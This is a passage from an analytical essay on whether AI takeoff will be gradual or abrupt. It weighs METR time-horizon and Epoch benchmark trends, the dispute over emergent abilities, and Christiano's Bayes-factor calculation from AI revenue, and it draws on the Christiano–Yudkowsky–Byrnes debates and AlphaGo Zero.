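The top row matches so well partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Both suites show faster growth since 2024, but how much faster depends on the tasks. With the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed.

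The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. An 89-day doubling time, taken literally, would be about seventeenfold a year. The essay attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Laboratories could increase the computing power they used for this very quickly while it was a small share of their total, and the essay expects growth to slow once it is a large share, in 2026 or 2027.

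The level of the recent horizons is much less certain than their growth. In March 2026 METR (2026) explained that it had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about fourteen and a half hours to just under twelve. Other defensible choices would lower it further. For example, leaving out the tasks that METR has made public brings it to seven hours and eleven minutes.

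These choices matter because the suite has few tasks left that are hard enough to test the best models. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current figures, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. From about that point, the suite could not have distinguished steady progress from a large jump.

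Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this remains untested.

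At a doubling time of 196 days, ten years of progress multiplies the time horizon by about 400,000. A model that jumped ten years ahead from GPT-4's level would have managed tasks that take a person nearly twelve working years. Even a "moderate" discontinuity in AI would therefore look a lot like an abrupt takeoff, so its absence from this record is not very informative. Comparing measured progress with the long-run trend is more useful. Growth from GPT-4's level at the long-run rate would have produced a horizon of about two and a half hours by February 2026, but METR measured twelve hours. The difference amounts to about 15 months of extra progress, which built up over three years and many releases.

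METR replaced the exhausted suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced the change in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes an exponential trend that continues on much longer tasks wherever a computer can check the answer. That account does not report the slowdown that the essay forecast for 2026 or 2027.

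### An index of many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year compared with 8. The index covers a much wider range of tests than METR's suite, and both show a speed-up beginning at about the same time.

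Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the most recent record when it was released on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They note that scores have risen faster since late 2024, when laboratories began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Fable 5.2 is above even this faster trend, though they add that it is "just one data point".

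At 15 points a year, five points is four months of progress. It arrived a little over two months after Astra, so in AI Impacts' unit this is a discontinuity of about two months.

Two features of the index make it look smooth. It averages over many tests, so a sudden gain on one of them barely changes the total. It also tracks the best model from any company, so one company's release can hide another's pause. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure general ability, but it could hide a sudden gain in a single very important ability, such as skill at AI research.

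Grace found a fairly sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 historical trends. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, AI is unusual, because its growth rate on Epoch's index nearly doubled without a visible jump in the level.

### Steep rises on single tests

Progress on individual tests looks very different. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets of problems, however, because Epoch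 found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, which reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. No model could have scored close to 100% on the original set if many of its reference answers were wrong.

Scores rose faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI must work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score among leading models was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The 37-point difference shows how much of a benchmark jump can come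 from the software around a model.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models struggled to win the strategy card video game Slay the Spire, and six months later won more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty.

Steady progress can produce rises as steep as these. Suppose every task on a test takes a person the same time, and models' horizon doubles every 89 days. In METR's formula, if β is 1, the success rate is 5% when the horizon is one nineteenth of the task length and 95% when it is 19 times the task length. Going from 5% to 95% takes 8.5 doublings, or about two years. If β is 2, it takes half as many doublings, or about one year. For most of the time before and after that, the score hardly moves. Test makers also tend to choose problems that the best current models fail, so a new test usually starts at the bottom of such a curve. FrontierMath's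 14-month rise fits this pattern fairly well. ARC-AGI-3's rise in less than six months is harder to fit, though the test is too new for anyone to know the normal rate of progress on it.

The strongest candidate for a real jump is in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon for this ability, and its median forecast passed 7 minutes by 2028 and reached 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then ran Astra on the same tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider possible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. If 30 minutes is right, Astra arrived about three years ahead of the forecast. Near the bottom of the range, it was still more than a year ahead. The estimate is rough because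 Astra came close to exhausting this suite as well. But the forecast was made only a few months earlier on seven years of data, and its large error is much better evidence of a jump than a rapid rise on a new test.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

From 2022 onwards, researchers debated similar jumps in performance plotted against model size rather than date. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of its examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers across a wide range of sizes, and then the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

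This seemed to support people who expected AI to improve abruptly. If useful skills appear without warning as models grow, a skill such as AI research might too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mainly from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer consists of five symbols and the model gets each one right with probability p. If only a fully correct answer earns credit, the model's score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so a steady improvement looks like a leap. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit, the curves became smooth. They also produced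 apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable metric.

The argument explains many jumps, but it doesn't make them unimportant. An engineer who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right. If a real-world task requires complete success, a smooth gain in the underlying skill will produce a sudden gain in the model's usefulness. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that smoother measures often improve before the jump, but knowing this isn't enough to predict where the jump will come.

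Later work also found sudden improvements that persist when tasks are scored with partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by their size. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular value, even when the researchers used continuous metrics. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. So some abilities do seem to have thresholds, even though loss itself changes smoothly. The smooth form of the abrupt view predicts this pattern on a larger scale, although nobody has shown that self-improvement works like those tasks.

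A mathematical proof is an all-or-nothing result. In late November 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof stands, AI's record on that problem went from nothing to complete success, regardless of whether the ability behind it had grown slowly or suddenly.

### Which quantity belongs on the vertical axis?

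The historical cases show that one event can be a jump on one measure and unremarkable on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of that energy. The size of a jump also depends on the trend used. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which accelerates faster than any exponential and fits the earlier warships better.

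METR's horizon has a similar problem, because a tenfold increase in task length may not always be the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and otherwise rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If this is right, METR's chart exaggerates how much models improved between 2023 and early 2025, when they crossed the 2 to 30 minute range. The same doubling time afterwards would represent faster improvement, so measuring progress by difficulty instead of task length could make the recent acceleration larger.

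The measured horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of twelve hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. The lower figure matters more for judging when a company can stop checking an AI's work.

How fast progress appears depends most on the kind of task. METR's original suite consists of well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, which labs can train models on by reinforcement learning. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real research work is progressing much more slowly than the benchmark charts suggest. It cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, and figures showing that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80%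 success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more favorable picture, reporting that the company's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours from 23% to 46% between March and October.

Naam's objection is a good one against people who read a twelve-hour horizon as the ability to do any twelve-hour job. But it gives little support to the abrupt view, because the slower progress on messy work is gradual too. The gap between the horizon chart and messy work would matter more if judgment were the ability that starts a takeoff. The smooth chart would then measure the wrong ability, and judgment would still be near the bottom of its S-curve, where there is little warning of a steep rise.

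### Progress that outsiders do not see

Benchmark records mostly cover models that companies have released. A company may use a stronger model internally for months, so a jump in capability could happen without appearing on any public chart. A takeoff lasting a few weeks could begin and end between two releases.

In 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. METR equated the result with about two years of earlier progress in one year. This is a substantial acceleration, but by AI Impacts' measure it puts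 Anthropic only about one year ahead of its old trend.

Including unreleased models can change the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single step at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's leading model of spring 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading and point to a faster rate instead. A step and a faster rate are hard to tell apart when only a few models come afterward, but the difference matters because a step is a small discontinuity, whereas a faster rate is what the early stages of a gradual takeoff would look like. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions.

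The observation to update on is therefore narrower than "AI progress has been gradual". METR's and Epoch's aggregate measures rose from 2019 to 2026 with no visible jump equal to two or more years of progress, and they rose faster from 2024 onwards. Results on single tests were much more erratic, and in at least one case a model was probably years ahead of trend. The record does not show that progress was smooth on every ability that matters, and its good evidence about what happens between releases covers only one company over roughly one year.

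## How large an update does AI's commercial growth justify?

Nobody who held the abrupt view wrote down a benchmark curve for 2019–2026, so any estimate of how likely METR's smooth chart was under that view is partly guesswork. Revenue is easier to work with. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about it in 2021, and in 2023 Christiano published a short calculation that converts AI's revenue into a Bayes factor.

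### Christiano's calculation

Most people in the debate accept that growth will eventually be explosively fast, but they disagree about how much AI will be doing in the economy before then. Christiano proposed measuring this by the yearly revenue of large, general-purpose AI models in the period before AI can double world output every year. On the gradual view, that revenue climbs to tens of trillions of dollars, and full automation of the economy looks like a continuation of the trend. On the abrupt view, revenue stays lower. Christiano did not know how much lower, so he took a range from $10 million a year, roughly the scale of ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just short of the gradual view's figure.

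That range covers six powers of ten. Christiano supposed that a believer in abrupt takeoff spreads her probability evenly over them, so she thinks takeoff is as likely to begin while revenue is between $10 million and $100 million as while it is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

He guessed that the relevant revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023. Going from $10 million to $1 billion takes two of the six powers of ten. On the abrupt view, then, there was a one-in-three chance that takeoff would begin before revenue got that high, and a two-in-three chance of what people actually saw, which was $1 billion of revenue and no takeoff. On the gradual view, revenue was sure to pass $1 billion at some point. Dividing 1 by 2/3 gives a Bayes factor of 3/2. By $100 billion, four of the six powers of ten have gone, the abrupt view gives the observation a probability of one third, and the factor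 is 3. In general:

F = log₁₀(revenue ÷ $10 million) ÷ 6

Bayes factor = 1 ÷ (1 − F)

F is the share of the range that revenue has already passed. The factor of 3 at $100 billion includes the factor of 3/2 at $1 billion, so applying both would count the earlier growth twice. Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion contributes a factor of 2, because it covers half of the range that remained at $1 billion.

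Christiano compared this to two people who disagree about when the world will end. Alice is sure it will end at time 1, while Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. The longer the world goes on, the less likely Bob's theory becomes relative to Alice's, through no fault in Bob's reasoning.

The 1 in the formula is an assumption too. The gradual view says revenue will pass $100 billion before the strongest AI exists, but it doesn't say this will happen by 2026. Someone who held the gradual view in 2023 might have expected a long commercial slump first. If she gave revenue of this size by now a probability of only 0.8, that number replaces the 1 and the factor shrinks by a fifth. (A believer in abrupt takeoff can use the same argument about dates, so the correction may partly cancel.)

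### The calculation with 2026 revenue

Christiano thought in 2023 that revenue was on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not faster. It grew much faster than that. Anthropic told American regulators, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). A run rate converts recent sales into a yearly pace, so it is higher than the past year's revenue when a company is growing. OpenAI does not publish its accounts, but its annualised revenue was reportedly about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Both figures are unaudited.

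They total about $131 billion, which is 13,100 times $10 million. This gives F = 0.69 and a Bayes factor of 3.2. The table applies the formula to three priors.

| Prior credence in abrupt takeoff | After $1 billion (factor 1.5) | After $100 billion (factor 3) | After $131 billion (factor 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 75% | 74% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 24% |
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 3% |

Someone who began at 50% should now think an abrupt takeoff fairly unlikely. Someone who began at 90% should still think it more likely than not, and someone who began at 99% should only drop to 97%. At $1 trillion the factor would be 6, which would lower 50% to 14% and 90% to 60%.

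The exact revenue figures have little effect on the factor. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September, whereas *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says the company told investors that month that the annual pace was about $50 billion. Using the higher number raises the factor from 3.2 to 3.3. The Russian report also says that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Halving Anthropic's figure would still leave a factor of 2.9.

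Quarterly revenue can also be used instead of run rates. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to an unnamed person in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four such quarters would total $108 billion, which gives a factor of 3.1. Errors of 20% or even 50% make little difference on a log scale.

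### Did the abrupt view predict anything about revenue?

Christiano complained that believers in abrupt takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, were not acknowledging this evidence. Several people answered him, most persistently Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who himself thinks an abrupt takeoff is likely. Byrnes thinks language models are not early versions of AGI, so questions about their future revenue are about a different technology. He compared this to physics, where the half-life of tritium can't be derived from the law of conservation of energy. It would be silly to treat the law as spreading its predictions evenly from a femtosecond to the age of the universe, and then lower our credence in it when somebody measures the half-life. A physicist who believes the law would predict the half-life from other things she knows. Byrnes said he would likewise predict AI revenue from what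 the systems can do and how big their markets are, and that Christiano had no right to attribute to him a range of $10 million to $10 trillion.

The analogy works for a claim about AGI alone, but Christiano answered that an abrupt takeoff is a claim about both AGI and the world it arrives in. If language models transformed the economy before AGI existed, that would be a gradual takeoff, whatever one called the models. So anyone who predicts an abrupt takeoff is also predicting that the impact of such systems will stay below some level before AGI, perhaps $10 trillion a year. Christiano allowed that a believer might expect impact could reach $1 trillion but be very unlikely to grow from there to $10 trillion. In that case, growth so far should not change her credence, and the whole update would come later. But he wanted to know what principle makes $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

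Byrnes partly answered this by saying he expected language models to become about as important as the internet or the printing press and then level off, mainly assisting skilled people instead of replacing them. He also argued that the early milestones had been obvious to everyone. The translation industry was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. He concluded that nobody sensible would have predicted that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion, so passing that mark should not change anyone's view. He admitted that he was guessing what people would have said and had not checked.

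In 2023 this was a good objection to the factor of 3/2, but it has weakened since. Two companies now earn more than twice as much as that entire translation market. In the same thread, Byrnes called $1 billion a drop in the bucket compared with an information-technology industry worth more than $1 trillion a year. The present total is more than a tenth of that $1 trillion.

Another participant defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. On this account, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak kind of thinking from a strong kind that scales into generality, and revenue is not part of the theory. He would update if a language model's output showed the strong kind. Revenue makes him less sure how much money the weak kind can earn, but has little bearing on whether the distinction is real. The participant agreed that the revenue was more likely under the gradual view, but only by a factor of perhaps four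 at most. Someone with a firm prior can update by that much and still favor the same hypothesis.

Christiano thought this understated the importance of a factor of two, which in his experience is about as much evidence as one normally gets for choosing between realistic views of a messy subject. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had readily criticized people for giving only a 50% chance to a pandemic response as inept as the real one, which is also a factor of two. Ten such factors lower a credence from 99.9% to 50%, so a person cannot keep ignoring a couple of them every few years.

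Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would be mildly surprised to see AI become a big deal without AGI. That fits Christiano's range better than Byrnes's objection would suggest. Under the abrupt view, the calculation gives the AI industry a one-in-three chance of passing $100 billion, which is roughly the size Yudkowsky had pictured. Someone who saw an outcome with that probability could reasonably be mildly surprised.

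### Changing the range

Byrnes was right that the range came from Christiano and not from anyone who believes in abrupt takeoff. The next table keeps revenue at $131 billion and changes only the range of levels expected under the abrupt view.

| Range for revenue before an abrupt takeoff | Bayes factor | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $1 trillion | 5.7 | 15% |
| $10 million to $10 trillion (Christiano's) | 3.2 | 24% |
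| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 | 29% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 | 32% |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 1.7 | 37% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 50% |

Christiano was willing to extend the top of the range to $100 trillion, since by his own definition the gradual view isn't safely right until AI is earning on that scale. Starting the range at $1 billion accounts for Byrnes's point that everyone expected AI to earn that much. Neither change is unreasonable, and together they nearly halve the factor. A range that stopped at $100 billion, which is closer to the original idea of a brain in a basement, would have an infinite factor, because events have already refuted it.

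The last row describes the view that gradual growth is improbable only between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in revenue. Someone who holds this view needn't update now, but she would have to update against it by a factor of 2 at about $3 trillion, and by a factor that grew without limit as revenue approached $10 trillion. She can't also cite the years up to 2026 as evidence for her theory over the gradual view, because both predicted the same thing.

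The log scale matters even more than the end points. If people who expect an abrupt takeoff spread their probability evenly over *dollars* from zero to $10 trillion, $131 billion would cover only 1.3% of the range and the factor would be 1.01. Hardly anybody who imagines a small team in a basement would accept that distribution, because it makes takeoff ten times as likely to begin between $5 trillion and $10 trillion as below $500 billion. But it shows that the factor of 3.2 depends on treating the small team as a serious possibility. This evidence counts less against defenders who have dropped the small team and now expect an abrupt takeoff inside a giant company. However, they adopted that view after the revenue had started to appear, and the test should use the view people held beforehand.

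A range from $1 billion upwards seems the fairest compromise, since it excludes milestones that even sceptics expected. It gives a factor of around 2, or a little less if this much revenue by now was not certain on the gradual view.

### Revenue as a stand-in for impact

Christiano was interested in how much AI does in the world, and revenue only approximates that. He warned that revenue is very sensitive to unimportant accounting questions, such as whether a transaction happens inside a firm or between two firms. A company that uses its own model to improve its search engine may book no AI revenue for it, while a start-up that pays for a model with investors' money adds to AI revenue even if its product is useless.

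He suggested cost as a more robust measure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. Adding these losses to revenue gives the two companies combined operating costs of about $38 billion for the quarter, or $154 billion a year, which makes the factor 3.3. Switching from revenue to cost makes almost no difference, even though OpenAI spends more than two dollars for each dollar it earns.

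The error could be larger if revenue misses most of the impact, since customers usually pay less than a service is worth to them and the total above leaves out Google, Microsoft and every Chinese company. If the true impact were ten times the revenue, about $1.3 trillion a year, the factor would be 6.8. If it were a tenth of the revenue, because much of the spending is experimental and will not last, the factor would be 2.1. The evidence would therefore point the same way after a ten-fold error in either direction, at least on Christiano's original range.

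The $131 billion figure is about a thousandth of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. On a log scale, AI has covered most of the distance from a negligible share of the economy to transforming it, but in absolute terms it has barely started. For the gradual view to be right, the rest of that growth must happen before the strongest AI exists, and nobody has observed that yet.

### If the time is too short

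Christiano conceded that one realistic view implies an abrupt takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems. Someone might expect AGI very soon, for reasons to do with AGI itself, which would leave too little time for the revenue of lesser systems to grow large. On this view, however useful language models were, takeoff would come before they had much economic impact.

AI revenue grew about fourfold a year, from Christiano's guess of $1 billion in 2023 to $131 billion in late 2026. At that pace it would reach $10 trillion around the end of 2029. Growth may well be slower. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat from September to November, and Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to 47%, although 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year.

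Someone who is sure that the strongest systems will arrive by the end of 2027 would, on the same trend, expect revenue of around $550 billion by then, about half of one per cent of world output. Revenue would have no time to reach tens of trillions, so her timeline already excludes the gradual view as Christiano states it. The takeoffs left for her to choose among all begin with revenue in the hundreds of billions, and the $131 billion so far does not help her choose. One fellow forecaster recalls Christiano saying in conversation that takeoff is probably fast if AGI comes within ten years or so, though the forecaster asked to be corrected if that was wrong.

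Forecasters with short timelines also lose credibility if AGI doesn't arrive when they expected. Another participant in the thread thought the calculation reflected only this effect. In this view, Yudkowsky had thought AGI might arrive by 2023 and Christiano had not, so its absence favoured Christiano by a factor of about 1.5. Christiano doubted that their timelines were so different, and said he had given transformative AI by 2023 a probability of about 5% in 2010 and 2% in 2018. He thought they disagreed about whether weak AI systems would have a large impact.

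Calendar time and revenue give different updates for the period since 2023. Suppose someone who expected an abrupt takeoff had given it an equal chance in each of the next ten years. About three and a half years have passed without one, so the odds should shift by a factor of about 1.5 toward a view that ruled out a takeoff this early. If the probability had been spread over twenty years, the factor would be only 1.2. Christiano's method, applied to revenue growth from $1 billion to $131 billion, gives 2.1. Revenue is the better measure if it tracks how close AI is to the threshold, but if the threshold depends on some unrelated discovery, calendar time is better and the update is smaller.

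Byrnes (2025) has since defended the unrelated discovery at length in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects superintelligence to come from a small group working on a new kind of AI, with little computing power and essentially no warning. He thinks that shortly beforehand this kind of AI will be a niche subject with a few enthusiasts and perhaps a few commercial uses. He estimates that the new approach will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", which would give language models years to grow. His version therefore requires them to level off, and it becomes less likely the longer they keep growing.

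### Investment and the 2:1 estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave the other published number in the comments on Byrnes's essay. He put about 3% on a narrow and extreme form of the abrupt view, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip for AI) takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He said he might go a little higher out of deference to people who find it more likely. He did not think that events had falsified this view, but it made practically no prediction about early investment or economic impact, and Yudkowsky had predicted no early economic effects. The gradual view predicted massive investment, which had since appeared. Greenblatt called the update roughly 2:1, too little to matter much to anyone who had been very confident.

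If his 3% already includes that update, it would have been about 6% without it. Most of his doubt therefore comes from other sources, mainly arguments about how technologies develop. He expects people to first build a weaker version of any new kind of AI, combine it with language models, and run it on far more hardware than it will eventually need, all of which would spread out the transition. Still, he gave a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress would come before AI can fully automate AI research. The returns to more computing power might also rise sharply around the human level, a question Greenblatt (2025) discusses separately in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*

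Investment has grown since Greenblatt wrote. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion of future spending in total, nearly all of it on computing capacity. The company expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year until then. The abrupt view's riskiest commercial prediction was about investment, since Yudkowsky at first thought that his model all but ruled out spending in the trillions.

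### Why the factors do not multiply

Revenue gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2, Greenblatt's investment estimate gives 2, and the invented example of Bayes' rule gave 1.6 for smooth progress. Multiplying these would give about 10, enough to lower a credence of 50% to 9%, but only independent observations can be combined this way, and these are far from independent. Companies invest because they expect revenue, customers pay because the models keep getting better, and the models get better partly because of the investment.

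An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that high revenue, heavy investment and smooth benchmark curves all depend on whether large models become steadily more useful as companies scale them up. The probability that they do is 0.8 under the gradual view and 0.4 under the abrupt view. If they do, each of the three observations has a 0.9 chance of appearing. If they don't, each has a 0.1 chance. Takeoff speed makes no other difference to any of the observations.

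| Observations so far | Probability, gradual view | Probability, abrupt view | Correct factor | Factor from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.74 | 0.42 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Revenue and investment | 0.65 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Revenue, investment and smooth curves | 0.58 | 0.29 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

After the first observation, a person is already fairly sure that scaling works, so the second mostly confirms it and the third adds almost nothing. More observations of this kind could never push the combined factor above 2, which is 0.8 divided by 0.4. Someone who multiplied the factors for all three observations would lower their credence in an abrupt takeoff from 50% to 15%, but the evidence supports lowering it only to 33%.

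Real observations are less redundant than that. Investment could have run far ahead of revenue, as it does in a bubble, so learning that customers are paying justifies some further update even for someone who already knew about the data centres. But Christiano's 3.2 and Greenblatt's 2 are better read as estimates of the same update than as separate updates.

Evidence with a different cause would add more. World output is the obvious candidate, but for now it hardly changes the odds. It has stayed on its old trend, as Yudkowsky said it would, and the gradual view doesn't predict a visible effect yet either, because AI revenue is about a thousandth of output.

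## Would sudden jumps have counted as evidence for abrupt takeoff?

Believers in abrupt takeoff did not forecast benchmark curves, but they did react when AI made sudden jumps. Anyone who became more confident in abrupt takeoff after a jump should become less confident when no jump comes.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Yudkowsky gave this rule its name, conservation of expected evidence, in 2007. A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might hold after looking at some evidence, weighted by how probable she thinks each result is:

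P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

H is the hypothesis, E is an observation, and P(H | E) is her credence in H after seeing E. If seeing E would raise her credence, failing to see E must lower it, because her current credence has to equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Yudkowsky's illustration came from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 about how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. Spee noticed this because he saw many cases. Someone who followed a single case would have heard only half of the argument. Critics suspect believers in abrupt takeoff of similar reasoning, in which a leap in AI shows how fast capabilities can grow, while smooth improvement shows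 only that the threshold is still ahead.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone has a 50% prior on abrupt takeoff. She thinks a sudden jump in AI over the next few years is 40% likely if takeoff will be abrupt and 10% likely if it will be gradual. Her overall probability of a jump is therefore 25%.

| What she sees | How probable she thought it | Bayes factor | Credence in abrupt takeoff afterwards |
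|---|---|---|---|
| A jump | 25% | 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 | 80% |
| No jump | 75% | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 | 40% |

The probability-weighted average is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%, her starting credence. No choice of likelihoods can put both rows above 50%. She can keep the second row at 50% only if she gives a jump the same probability under both views, and then seeing a jump would not change her credence either.

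### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky clearly counted one jump, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, in his favour. The program used a single neural network and four of Google's specialised AI chips, and it reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that this fitted his side of the debate with Hanson much better than Hanson's, because the program had improved by discarding centuries of human knowledge of the game and a single laboratory had pulled well ahead of everyone else.

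Yudkowsky also stressed that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than professionals. He took this to mean that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He said that most of his case rested on self-improvement and did not need this kind of speed, but he thought the debate could start to settle in favour of fast gains before AI could improve itself.

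Anyone who counts fast gains below the threshold as some evidence for an abrupt takeoff must also accept that slow gains below it can be some evidence against one. A believer who counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence cannot later say that nothing below the threshold matters.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that his view had not led him to expect any of this. He would not have predicted AlphaGo, the program's predecessor, and he lost money betting against the speed of its progress. These events could still support his view if they were even less likely on Hanson's. But if AlphaGo was unlikely on both views, its absence would have been only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's.

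Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computers have long had simple general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most real problems need complicated combinations of these tools, so he thought one more could not be much evidence either way. He also thought that progress averaged over all domains had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might be centuries away.

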